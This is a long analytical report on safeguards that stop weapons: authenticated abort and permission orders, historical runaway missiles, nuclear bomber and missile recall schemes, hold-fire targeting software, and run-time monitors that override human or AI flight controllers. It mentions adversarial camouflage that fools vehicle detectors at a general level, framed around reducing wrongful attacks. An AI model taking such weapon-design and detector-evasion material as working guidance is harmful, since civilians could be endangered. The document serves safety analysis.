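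Authentication lets a weapon check that an order is genuine. In a common method, the operator and the weapon share a secret key, which the operator's equipment uses to calculate a short code, called a tag, from the exact contents of the order. The weapon repeats the calculation and ignores the order if the tags differ. A 64-bit tag is far harder to guess than Frankel's 32-bit destruct codes. Encryption cannot replace authentication, because an attacker may be able to alter an encrypted message without reading it, as Savchenko (2025) notes in a paper on beacon messages in space.

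An old order still carries a valid tag, so an enemy could record a genuine wave-off and replay it during a later attack, or replay old permission after the operator has stopped sending it. To prevent replay, each message can include a number that the weapon accepts only once. Permission should also name the weapon and the target, and carry an expiry time.

As with a lost-link time limit, a shorter expiry time means more needless stops. Suppose an operator sends permission once a second to a munition flying at 50 metres a second, and one message in ten fails to arrive at random:

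| Missed messages in a row before the weapon stops | Distance flown since the last permission | Chance of a needless stop in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 m | 96% |
| 5 | 250 m | 3% |
| 10 | 500 m | About 1 in 3 million |

The last figure is far too optimistic for real use, because a hill or a jammer blocks many messages in a row.

Expiry times also require a reliable clock. A weapon that takes the time from satellite navigation could accept an expired permission if an enemy spoofed the signal. An internal clock set before launch is safer, and even an ordinary quartz clock typically drifts by less than a tenth of a second in an hour.

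### Keys in captured weapons

An enemy may recover a weapon with its keys intact. Jajcay reports that in about 10% of sorties, the drone hit its target but the warhead did not explode. Those drones had no link keys to steal because their radio links were unencrypted, but a more advanced munition with an encrypted link would have keys to steal if it failed in the same way. If every weapon used the same key, capturing one would let the enemy forge orders to all of them.

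Designers can limit the damage by giving each weapon a separate key that works for only one mission. The weapon can also erase its key when the mission ends. The Global Hawk erased its classified data after receiving the false order, according to Time, but a weapon that suddenly loses power may not be able to.

Another option is a digital signature, which uses two keys. The operator keeps the key that signs orders, and the weapon carries only the key that checks them, so an enemy who captures the weapon cannot use it to forge orders. The drawback is that signatures are long. A common type is 512 bits and would take four seconds to send at 128 bits a second, which may be too long for a diving munition.

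### How often links fail in Ukraine

Jajcay kept unusually detailed figures during six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. Enemy jamming ended 31% of the team's sorties. Unannounced jamming by its own side ended about 3%, and interference from other drones ended at least another 3%. In total, link problems ended about 37% of sorties, and 43% hit their target.

The figures leave out missions that the team declined because of jamming, which makes the problem look smaller. But commanders sometimes ordered flights when jamming was almost certain, and the team used cheap analogue radios, which makes it look larger. Jajcay also does not separate loss of control from loss of video, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how often a well-protected abort order would fail.

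Newer links are probably better. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, for which Molloy interviewed 38 people in Ukraine and Australia, describes a shift to digital video links that hop between frequencies. But the workshop Schwennesen visited belonged to an elite unit, so its control links may be better than most.

Satellite relays avoid hills between the operator and the weapon, but they make many weapons dependent on one network. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed for about two and a half hours in July 2025 because of a fault in its own software (Protz, 2025, *Starlink back online overnight*). Ukrainian forces flew combat missions without video during the outage (Hunder, 2025, *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*). The founder of a Ukrainian system that collects drone video told Hunder that relying on such services was a "huge risk".

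Starlink failed along the whole front again that September, and service began to return after about half an hour, according to The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations*. The two outages lasted about three hours in total, less than 0.1% of the year, but each affected the entire front at once. If a fleet of stop-order weapons had relied on Starlink for abort orders, none of them could have been recalled during either outage, whereas permission weapons would all have stopped when they lost the signal.

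The company that owns a relay can also cut off its users. In early February 2026, SpaceX blocked Starlink terminals that were not registered in Ukraine, which worsened Russian military communications, according to the Polish research centre OSW (2026). The US-based Institute for the Study of War found that the block had reduced Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges. It also reported that Russian forces had been using mesh networks for long-range drone communications since late 2025.

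In a mesh network, each drone or ground station can pass on messages for the others, so an order can travel around a failed relay. If three routes each failed 31% of the time, independently of one another, all three would fail at once only 3% of the time. But every route ends at the weapon's own receiver, so a jammer near the target can block them all. An enemy that captures a relay still cannot forge an order if only the operator and the weapon hold the key, because the relay can pass on orders but cannot create them.

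Fibre-optic control avoids radio altogether. The drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies. The cable carries orders and video, and an enemy cannot jam either. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026 and cites later reports of 40 to 50. The spool is heavy, and the cable can snag on trees, so drones have to fly more slowly through dense vegetation.

The cable also makes it harder to call off an attack and try again. Jajcay, who had not flown these drones but had spoken to pilots who had, said the drones cannot easily circle a target or double back without tangling the cable. The pilot can still steer away, but may have to crash the drone somewhere else. Like any other drone, it needs a preset response to a lost link in case the cable breaks.

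Molloy reports that designers have also responded to jamming by adding autonomous guidance for the last part of the flight, which lets the attack continue when an abort order cannot get through.

### Limiting what a forged order can do

American nuclear commanders refused destruct charges because they feared an enemy could trigger them. The same risk applies to any abort channel, even an authenticated one, because someone may steal a key or find a flaw in the software.

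A designer can limit the damage from a forged abort order by restricting what the order can do. If the abort receiver can only end an attack, a perfect forgery wastes one weapon's mission but cannot select a new target, arm the warhead or move a boundary. If a weapon needs permission to continue its attack, the enemy could waste its mission by jamming it, without breaking any code. The designer can also limit what forged permission does. It might extend only an attack that the operator has already approved, and only until a fixed deadline that no message can change.

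A channel that accepts new targets is much more dangerous than one that accepts only an abort order. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that Milstar terminals let other units upload data to cruise missiles in real time. This helps commanders, but a forger who broke into such a channel might be able to redirect a missile. A separate abort receiver with no connection to the targeting system would avoid adding to that risk.

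The abort action itself can cause harm. A forged destruct order could blow up a weapon over a town, and a forged recall could send a live warhead back to its own side. The designer therefore has to choose an action that would be tolerable even if an enemy triggered it at the worst moment.

Losing one munition to a forged order may be an acceptable risk, but losing hundreds at once could decide a battle, which is another reason to give each weapon its own key. Separate keys slow the recall of a whole fleet, for example when a ceasefire begins. A single order that every weapon obeyed would be quicker, but it would also be the most valuable order for an enemy to steal.

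## Missiles and bombers: the record of recall and self-destruct

A stop order can fail without enemy interference. In five accidents between 1956 and 2022, apparently none of them caused by an enemy, a missile or target drone went where nobody meant to send it.

| Weapon | What could have stopped it | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Hellcat target drone, 1956 | Radio control, then fighters | Both failed |
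| Snark cruise missile, 1956 | A destruct command | The destruct system failed |
| S-200 anti-aircraft missile, 2001 | A self-destruct order | Disputed: nobody sent it, or the missile did not respond |
| Hsiung Feng III anti-ship missile, 2016 | A self-destruct device | No device on board |
| BrahMos cruise missile, 2022 | A self-destruct device | Apparently no device on board |

These cases show how safeguards fail but not how often, because a destruct system that works attracts less attention. Frankel mentions that a range safety officer remotely destroyed the space shuttle Challenger's boosters after the shuttle exploded. In August 2026 a Taiwanese rocket failed on its first test, and the institute running the test said the self-destruct system had kept the debris within a safe zone, Focus Taiwan reported.

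### Two runaways in 1956

On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched a Hellcat, an old fighter converted into a radio-controlled target drone, from Point Mugu in California. Controllers tried to steer it to a target area over the Pacific, but it did not respond and turned towards Los Angeles, according to The X-Hunters' *The Battle of Palmdale*. Two Scorpion interceptors fired more than 200 rockets at it, all of which missed. The rockets damaged property on the ground, according to Rasmussen's *The Battle of Palmdale*. If the Navy could stop the drone only through the radio it used for steering, a single fault disabled both the steering and the abort command.

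The Snark, a 22-tonne cruise missile designed to carry a nuclear warhead, had a separate destruct system. On 5 December 1956 the US Air Force launched one from Cape Canaveral to fly towards Puerto Rico and back. It drifted 8 miles to the right for every 100 miles it flew, then stopped responding to commands to correct its course. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day They Lost the Snark* (2004) describes how one island tracking station after another sent destruct signals, with no effect. Fighters in Puerto Rico took off too late to catch it. It was last seen off Venezuela, heading for the Amazon.

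The Air Force's analysis traced the failure to the power supply. The destruct system had an emergency battery, but switching to it required a minimum voltage from the missile's main supply. The main supply had dropped below that voltage, so the battery was unavailable when it was needed. Engineers gave later Snarks a second power circuit.

A design based on the railway principle would have treated the voltage drop as a command to end the flight. That would have stopped this Snark, but it would also have destroyed missiles with minor electrical faults. Only its fuel supply limited the flight. The magazine estimates that the missile had enough for about 2,450 miles, which would have taken it into northern Brazil.

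Fighters are an unreliable last resort. They brought down the American Reaper that strayed in Afghanistan in 2009, but they could not stop either of the 1956 runaways.

### Two missiles with no way to stop them

On 1 July 2016 a Taiwanese petty officer accidentally launched a Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile, from a navy corvette docked at Kaohsiung. The missile flew about 75 kilometres and hit a fishing boat, killing the captain and injuring three of the crew, according to DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016). The warhead did not explode. Taiwan's defence ministry said the missile was built to attack warships, and that hitting such a light boat had not been enough to detonate the warhead.

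The ministry also said that the crew had not destroyed the missile in flight because it had no self-destruct mechanism. The navy installs the mechanism only for formal exercises, and the corvette's "test of training results" did not count as one, according to Taipei Times' *Ministry seeks to debunk missile launch conspiracies* (2016). This policy makes some sense if the purpose is to make planned test firings safe, but it means that a missile launched by accident outside a formal exercise cannot self-destruct.

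Chen's *MND explains cause of missile incident* reports that the official investigation found a series of missteps and violations, and that the navy's chief of staff said unclear instructions had also contributed. Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016) adds poor supervision as a cause. A former corvette commander alleged that the crew had mishandled the missile's launch key. The ministry replied that the missile has no launch key, which answered the allegation but also meant that the missile lacked one possible barrier to an accidental launch.

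India's accident was potentially much more serious, because the missile landed in Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state. The Indian Air Force fired the unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile on 9 March 2022. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* concludes that the BrahMos does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism, which would have left no way to abort the flight.

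India's defence ministry first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (Kimball, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*), but a court of inquiry later found that three officers had departed from standard procedure, and the air force dismissed them that August (Kadidal, 2022). When one of the three challenged the dismissal in the Delhi High Court, the air force told the court that the missiles' combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box while the missiles were travelling in a convoy (The Defence Space, *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*). Unconfirmed reports cited by Businessworld say that the procedural violations had also overridden the missile's mechanical and electronic locks.

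Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani research institute, rejects the Indian account and thinks a deliberate launch is most likely. It is hard to see what India would have gained from one. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that the Indian government told the court the launch had embarrassed the country internationally and could have led to a "warlike situation". The missile had no warhead, but Pakistani radar operators could not have known that while it was in the air.

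### The airliner over the Black Sea

On 4 October 2001 a Siberia Airlines Tu-154 flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk crashed into the Black Sea, killing all 78 people on board. Ukrainian forces were holding an air-defence exercise in Crimea at the time. The Moscow-based Interstate Aviation Committee investigated the crash and concluded that an S-200 missile had hit the airliner. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001* describes how the missile missed its target drone, homed in on the airliner and exploded about 15 metres above it.

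Ukraine at first denied that its missile was responsible. About a week after the crash, the head of its Security Council conceded that an unintentional S-200 hit could be the cause, according to ABC News' *Russian and Ukrainian Officials*. Ukraine later paid $200,000 for each victim without accepting legal responsibility. In August 2007 a Kyiv appeals court upheld a ruling that the committee's findings did not prove its conclusion, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Court Decides Missile Not Behind Crash*. The Ukrainian government's lawyer argued that the committee's documents gave launch times up to a minute apart, and that the metal balls found at the crash site were too varied to have come from one warhead.

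The court did not consider what else might have destroyed the airliner, and the missile remains by far the best explanation. Why nothing stopped it is less clear, and there are three accounts:

- Ukrainian military officials initially said that the missile had self-destructed as intended.
- Felstead, in *Ukrainian missile was culprit in Black Sea shoot-down*, suggests that it flew on after failing to acquire the drone and may not have responded to commands from the ground.
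- Serhiy Balabanov, a retired Ukrainian security officer who was at the command post, says the order was never given. According to Balabanov, the missile's crew reported that guidance had failed and that the general in charge needed to order self-destruction, but the general began discussing a second launch instead.

The third account is the most detailed, but it comes from a 2016 newspaper interview that Russia's Investigative Committee republished while Russia was in conflict with Ukraine. It is also one man's memory of events 15 years earlier. If Balabanov is right, the safeguard may have been working but nobody used it.

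Balabanov also criticized the size of the danger area. Ukraine had closed the airspace out to 180 kilometres, although the missile's rated range was 255 kilometres and it could sometimes reach 300. Reports put the airliner 250 to 270 kilometres away. If the missile averaged a kilometre a second, it would have travelled from the edge of the closed area to the airliner in little more than a minute. An automatic limit at the edge would not have required a general to decide in that time.

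A homing missile that misses its target and keeps searching can lock onto another that nobody approved. The 1907 Hague rule that a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed addresses this danger, but only at sea.

### The bombers that turned back by default

The US Air Force found a much better safeguard for its nuclear bombers, mainly because a bomber can turn round. In the late 1950s its commanders feared that a surprise attack would destroy their bombers on the ground. Sending the bombers up at the first warning would save them, but the warning might be false. Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* reproduces a 1958 memo that describes the solution, which the Air Force called "Fail Safe":

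1. On a warning, the alert bombers take off and fly towards their targets.
2. Before take-off, each crew learns the point on its route where it must turn back.
3. If the crew has not received the "go" word by that point, it returns to base.

According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, the point at which a bomber turned back unless ordered to proceed varied from mission to mission, and a crew that received the order had to put it through several cross-checks. This was a permission design, because a bomber with a broken radio could not receive the order and turned back.

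In Air Force tests the "go" word reached 95% of the aircraft, so the safeguard would have turned back about one bomber in 20 from an attack that the president had ordered. The chief of staff expected better communications to raise the 95% figure to nearly 100%. But these were peacetime tests, and in a nuclear war an enemy might have jammed the order or destroyed the headquarters responsible for sending it.

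That possibility created pressure to let more people send the order. From February 1961 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, kept a command post in the air in case it lost its headquarters. President Eisenhower's administration had also begun to authorize some nuclear use in advance for emergencies (Burr, 2010). Such arrangements make permission less likely to fail to arrive when it should, but they can also make it more likely that someone gives it wrongly.

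The procedure, later known as "positive control", also governed bombers that were already in the air before any warning. In a test from September to December 1958, the Air Force kept B-52s flying continuously from a base in Maine. The crews received frequent radio messages that needed no reply, and only a different message would have committed them to an attack.

Sending the bombers up on a false alarm was risky, although the chief of staff's memo promised that they could take off "without the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false. The system relied on crews obeying their instructions. Burr cites a former B-52 pilot, Don Clawson, who wrote that no electronic lock prevented a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. Waiting for permission was also dangerous because the aircraft were carrying nuclear weapons. B-52s on airborne alert crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and both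 accidents scattered radioactive debris.

The procedure also could not protect against a false "go" order. In the 1962 novel *Fail-Safe*, a crisis begins when bombers receive attack orders by accident.

### Frankel's case for destroying missiles after launch

The same 1958 memo said that missiles "could not be turned back" after a false alarm. A ballistic missile's engines burn for only the first few minutes, and then the warhead coasts to its target. The warhead has no fuel to return and nowhere to land, so stopping it requires destroying or disarming it.

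In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that after an accidental or unauthorized launch, the country responsible must "immediately make every effort" to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out in 1990 that the United States had no means of doing so. Searches of Air Force and contractors' archives, and conversations with former senior officials, had turned up no official study of the idea.

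Frankel proposed a system that would carry out five steps:

1. Detect the launch, using the satellites that already watched for Soviet missiles.
2. Report it to a control centre.
3. Decide whether to abort.
4. Send the destruct code, normally through a satellite.
5. Tell the target country what is happening and where to look.

The people who could order a launch would also control the abort. Below that level, Frankel wanted different people to handle launching and destroying, so that a rogue crew could not block the order to destroy its missile.

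The best time to destroy the missile would be in mid-flight, far above the Earth. Destroying it while its engines were still burning would be simpler, because test missiles already carry the equipment, but investigating the launch could easily take longer than the burn. By mid-flight the target country would have seen the missile on radar, so Frankel wanted an explosion that the country could detect.

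Frankel considered two ways to destroy the warhead. A conventional charge could break it up in view of the other side's radar, but a country might fake such an explosion and leave the warhead intact. The other way was to detonate the nuclear warhead itself in space, at very low yield and near the highest point of its path, where satellites could detect the X-rays. This is an extreme example of a safe state, because the least dangerous option available is a nuclear explosion.

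### Objections and replies

Stolen codes were the main worry. Besides using random codes and a switch-off code, the system would have to replace its destruct codes regularly in case a spy had copied them. The missile could generate a new code and combine it with a random key that the control centre also held. Frankel's rule for combining them writes 1 where two digits match and 0 where they differ:

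| | |
|---|---|
| New destruct code | 011010 |
| Secret key | 110110 |
| Number sent over the line | 010011 |

The control centre applies the same rule to the number and the key, which gives back 011010. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing, as long as nobody uses the key twice.

This protects the code during transmission but not in storage. Frankel argued that a spy at one missile field could compromise only a small part of the force, and that separate storage sites would protect the rest. The final protection was the switch-off code, which works only if it reaches the missiles. If war had cut the links, an enemy with its own transmitter could still use stolen destruct codes.

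Some critics feared that a president who could cancel a launch might "play chicken" by firing missiles as a threat. Frankel replied that 40 years of nuclear history hardly suggested this was realistic. Frankel also argued that an abort system could make launch on warning, the policy of firing before incoming missiles arrive, a more believable deterrent, because leaders would have about 20 more minutes to check whether the attack was real.

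This reply is the weakest part of the case. The other side would see the missiles coming and might not wait 20 minutes to find out whether the country that launched them meant to destroy them before impact. Frankel recognized the danger of retaliation when discussing a single accidental launch, and it would be far greater with many missiles in flight.

The remaining objection, raised by the retired submarine commanders, was reliability. Frankel answered that the electronics were conventional and that, if forced to choose, these officers preferred a destruct system to the electronic locks on other American nuclear weapons. A destruct system acts only after launch, so it cannot stop a commander from firing as a lock can. The officers' preference does not show that the equipment would work. The Snark's destruct system failed when the Air Force needed it, and in a 2002 test the Storm Shadow's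 safety system brought down a missile that was working properly.

### Whether any state has adopted the idea

There appears to be no public confirmation that any state has built the system Frankel proposed. The United States had not built it by 1990, and Allen and Levin were still arguing for an abort link in 2024. American policy concentrates instead on preventing a wrongful launch. According to a 2024 letter published by the Arms Control Association, the Air Force requires software safeguards that make it much easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one.

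India may be an exception. In an article on another subject, the Federation of American Scientists says in passing that India's nuclear-armed missiles, unlike the BrahMos, have a self-destruct mechanism. The remark does not establish whether the mechanism is triggered by a command from the ground or automatically when a missile goes off course. If the remark is correct, India uses a safeguard for its nuclear missiles that the United States rejected.

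### What carries over to autonomous munitions

The nuclear debate is only a partial guide to cheap munitions, because a false abort matters much less for them. Even a small risk of stolen codes weighed heavily for American nuclear missiles, since an enemy who could destroy them in flight might remove the threat that was supposed to prevent a nuclear war. Stopping one loitering munition saves only one target. Strategic Air Command's reason for refusing destruct charges is therefore a weak argument against an abort receiver on a munition, unless one stolen key would work on thousands of them.

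The more munitions a force has, the stronger the case for having some way to stop one. Suppose one weapon in 10,000 launches by accident or goes astray each year. A country with 400 nuclear missiles would expect one such incident every 25 years, while an army with 100,000 munitions would expect ten a year. An abort system that worked nine times in ten would be a poor guarantee against a nuclear explosion, but it would reduce the army's incidents from ten a year to one.

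Frankel's security measures are harder to copy because they rely on the weapons sitting in guarded silos, where technicians can test the receivers and change the codes. An autonomous munition may spend years in a crate before a soldier launches it near the front, and the enemy may recover it afterwards. Frankel's missile would also spend much of its flight in space with a clear view of a satellite, whereas an autonomous munition flies low and often close to jammers.

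Loitering munitions have more in common with the bombers, because they can wait and some can return. A designer could set a point short of the target area where the munition turns back unless it receives fresh permission. It should be over ground where a crash would do little harm, and far enough from enemy jammers for the message to get through. In free space, a jammer's signal is 16 times weaker at 20 kilometres than at 5. The bombers' 95% would probably be acceptable for a cheap munition too, as long as the 5% that turn back have somewhere safe to go.

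## Software that holds fire when it is unsure

A munition that has permission to attack may still pick the wrong target. Hold-fire software tries to prevent this by making "do not attack" the default. The weapon attacks an object only if all four of these tests pass:

| Test | Condition |
|---|---|
| Class | The software identifies the object as a type on an approved list, such as a tank |
| Confidence | The software's score for that identification is above a set threshold |
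| Location | The object is inside the permitted strike area, with a margin for position error and blast |
| Time | The operator's permission has not expired |

The weapon must also hold fire if a test gives no result, for example because jamming has made its position uncertain. Otherwise a fault could disable a test without anyone noticing. But every test blocks some attacks that should have gone ahead. If four tests each wrongly reject 5% of valid targets, independently of one another, the weapon will wrongly hold fire on about 19% of them.

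A cap on engagements limits how many attacks the weapon can make before a human must renew its authority. A draft text in the UN talks on autonomous weapons includes a limit of this kind. The software applies the four tests to each object separately, so if it mistakes one farm lorry for a rocket launcher, it will probably mistake the next one too. With a cap of three, it can hit at most three lorries before someone has a chance to intervene.

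A loitering munition that destroys itself already has a cap of one attack. But an army that launches 100 of them with the same software could repeat a mistake 100 times, so the cap has to cover the whole group. The munitions could keep a shared count by radio, though jamming would stop them from updating it. It would be simpler for the commander to give only ten of the 100 permission to attack and make the rest wait. Before the commander lets more of them attack, someone needs to find out what the first ten hit, which may require another drone because each munition destroys its own camera.

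### Choosing the threshold

Raising the score threshold for an attack reduces wrong selections, but also correct ones. Suppose a weapon examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. Raising the threshold might cut the share of targets it selects from 95% to 70%, and the share of everything else from 2% to 0.1%.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Targets selected | 9.5 | 7 |
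| Other objects selected | 19.8 | 1 |
| Targets missed | 0.5 | 3 |
| Share of selections that are correct | 32% | 88% |

A detector that finds 95% of targets and wrongly selects only 2% of other objects sounds accurate, yet about two-thirds of its selections are wrong. Other objects outnumber targets by 99 to 1, so even 2% of them comes to about 20. In general,

share correct = (targets × detection rate) ÷ (targets × detection rate + other objects × false-alarm rate)

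The high threshold misses 2.5 more targets than the low one and avoids about 19 wrong attacks. It looks clearly better in a town, but it might not be for soldiers facing an armoured column. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were targets, the low threshold would miss 25 of them and select 10 other objects, while the high one would miss 150 targets. If only one object were a target, even the high threshold would on average select more wrong objects than targets.

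A designer therefore needs to estimate how common targets will be to choose a sensible threshold. Almost any detector will look good when tested on a range full of tanks.

The calculation also assumes that the software classifies each object once. A weapon using live video may classify the same object hundreds of times. If each classification has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 100 classifications have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one. Requiring the same result several times in a row helps with random errors, but it does little if the same shadow makes a tractor look like a tank in every frame.

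### Why a high score can be wrong

Ideally, software that gives objects a score of 95% is right about 95% of them. Engineers can check this with test images, but only for the conditions in those images. If snow raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, the software would select about 10 wrong objects at the high threshold instead of one. The scores would not reveal these errors, because all the wrong objects would score above the threshold.

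An ordinary classifier has to assign every object to one of the classes it learned, as the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains. A classifier that learned only tanks, lorries and cars will call a combine harvester one of the three. "Open-set recognition" adds the option of rejecting an object as unknown. Doing this well is difficult because unknown objects vary so widely, and the software still has to recognize the known ones reliably.

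Many methods for detecting unfamiliar images use the classifier's own uncertainty, or measure how far an image is from the training images in the network's internal representation. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measures unfamiliarity. For example, the software may be uncertain about a half-hidden tank even though it has seen many tanks, and may confidently classify an unfamiliar harvester as a tank. They found that larger models and more training data do not fix the problem.

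*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports more encouraging results from standard tests, in which several detectors separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well, but they were much worse at telling one kind of unfamiliar image from another. A weapon can hold fire without identifying why an image is unfamiliar, but its operator would want to know whether the cause was snow or enemy deception.

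Military images are hard for publicly available software. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detection models on 3,316 video frames from France and Norway. The frames showed people, tanks and other vehicles, sometimes in snow or partly behind trees. They were new and private, so none of the models could have trained on them.

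The best model's average precision approached 30%. This score combines missed objects and false alarms across all confidence thresholds, so it does not mean that 30% of the detections were correct. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved results on aerial images but worsened them on ground-level images.

These results do not measure the performance of real weapons, whose makers can train on military images. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial. But the test was easier than a weapon's task in one respect. It put tanks and civilian cars in a single "vehicle" class, so a detector could get a perfect score without being able to tell them apart.

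An enemy can also deceive the software. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a patterned film that deceived image-recognition models in 66% to 73% of physical tests, depending on the type of model. The target was a 1:18 scale model car. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports another small test, using images projected onto 3D-printed scenes, in which camouflage hid every vehicle from the detector. *VFACamou* (2026) presents clothing that made eight detectors less likely to find people in drone images. Scale models and projections are much easier to control than a battlefield, so these methods may work less well in combat.

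If camouflage hides a real target, software that holds fire when unsure does not attack it. This error is less dangerous for civilians, but it gives the enemy an easy defence. A pattern that made a bus score highly as an armoured vehicle would be worse, because the bus would pass both the class and confidence tests and only the location and time limits would protect its passengers.

### A simple program that overrides a complex one

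NASA's Safeguard geofence monitor is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple program limits a complicated one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes another example, the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that saved an American F-16 in May 2016. The student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As the instructor, flying nearby, radioed for the third time, the system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

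A basic system of this kind repeats four steps:

1. The main controller, which may be a human or an AI, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts whether the aircraft could still stay within its limits by switching to a backup manoeuvre.
3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it could not, the backup manoeuvre takes over.

Like Safeguard, the monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit the wall yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

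The monitor is easier to verify than the main controller because it only has to keep the aircraft safe, not complete the mission. Engineers also do not have to repeat the verification whenever they change the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and see the monitor as an addition to it.

### The X-62A flight tests

The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test new flight software. In 2023, AI programs flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), a statement from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, said the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

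The AI had learned in simulations that did not include the aircraft's structural limits, so the developers added them before the live dogfights. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that the two pilots on board never had to take control from the AI in the flights leading up to the dogfights. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the team had put fail-safes in place and that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. These are good results for the AI, but they give little evidence about how well an override would work.

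Tests in September 2024 were a better trial of the override. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 tests in which a human pilot flew the X-62A and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and location. Their system did not switch abruptly to the backup manoeuvre, a level turn away from the boundary. It blended the two sets of commands:

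command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−β × margin)

The margin is how close the aircraft would come to a limit if it began the backup manoeuvre now. β sets how late the system intervenes. If β is 1, the backup has 5% of the control at a margin of 3 units and 37% at a margin of 1. At zero margin, the backup has full control.

The aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet and did not cross the geofence. It exceeded its g-force limits by a fraction of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the system's model predicted. Singletary and colleagues had proved mathematically that the system was safe, but only for a simplified model of the aircraft. A larger margin would have prevented the overshoot.

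The monitor overrode a human pilot in these tests, not an AI. The tests are still relevant to AI because the monitor responds to a dangerous command the same way whoever gives it, and a pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) also describes simulations in which a monitor supervised a neural network flying the X-62A.

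### What a monitor cannot check

A monitor needs something it can measure and a limit to compare it with. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that most existing monitors check for things like collisions and road boundaries. It proposes extending them to whole missions, but the added checks still rely on measurable conditions, such as whether a vehicle will enter a restricted region or exceed its remaining budget.

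A weapon's monitor could therefore enforce the location and time tests and count engagements against the cap. It could also check that the confidence score was above the threshold, but not whether the score was justified. No instrument on a munition measures whether a person is a civilian. A monitor that judged this would need its own image recognition, which would be about as hard to verify as the software it was checking. If both programs had learned from similar images, both could misclassify the same unfamiliar scene, a common-cause failure.

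### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it (a permission design), while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (a stop-order design).

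In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with Patriot as an engineering psychologist. According to Hawley, the designers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from an American defence against nuclear missiles. That defence would have operated at the edge of space, where there would have been few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace.

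On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the classification criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria as the aircraft began its descent.

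The Tornado also failed to answer the battery's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. Its transponder had probably lost power without warning the crew. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

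Patriot's software treated the Tornado's failure to reply to an identification signal as evidence that it was hostile, whereas hold-fire software would have treated it as a reason not to shoot. But a real anti-radiation missile doesn't reply either, so a battery that waited for proof might be destroyed by one.

A human decided to fire. The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute, and that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the time as less than ten seconds. The two figures may count from different moments, such as when the aircraft first appeared on the radar and when the software classified it as a missile. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that they had fired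 in "perceived self-defense" within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

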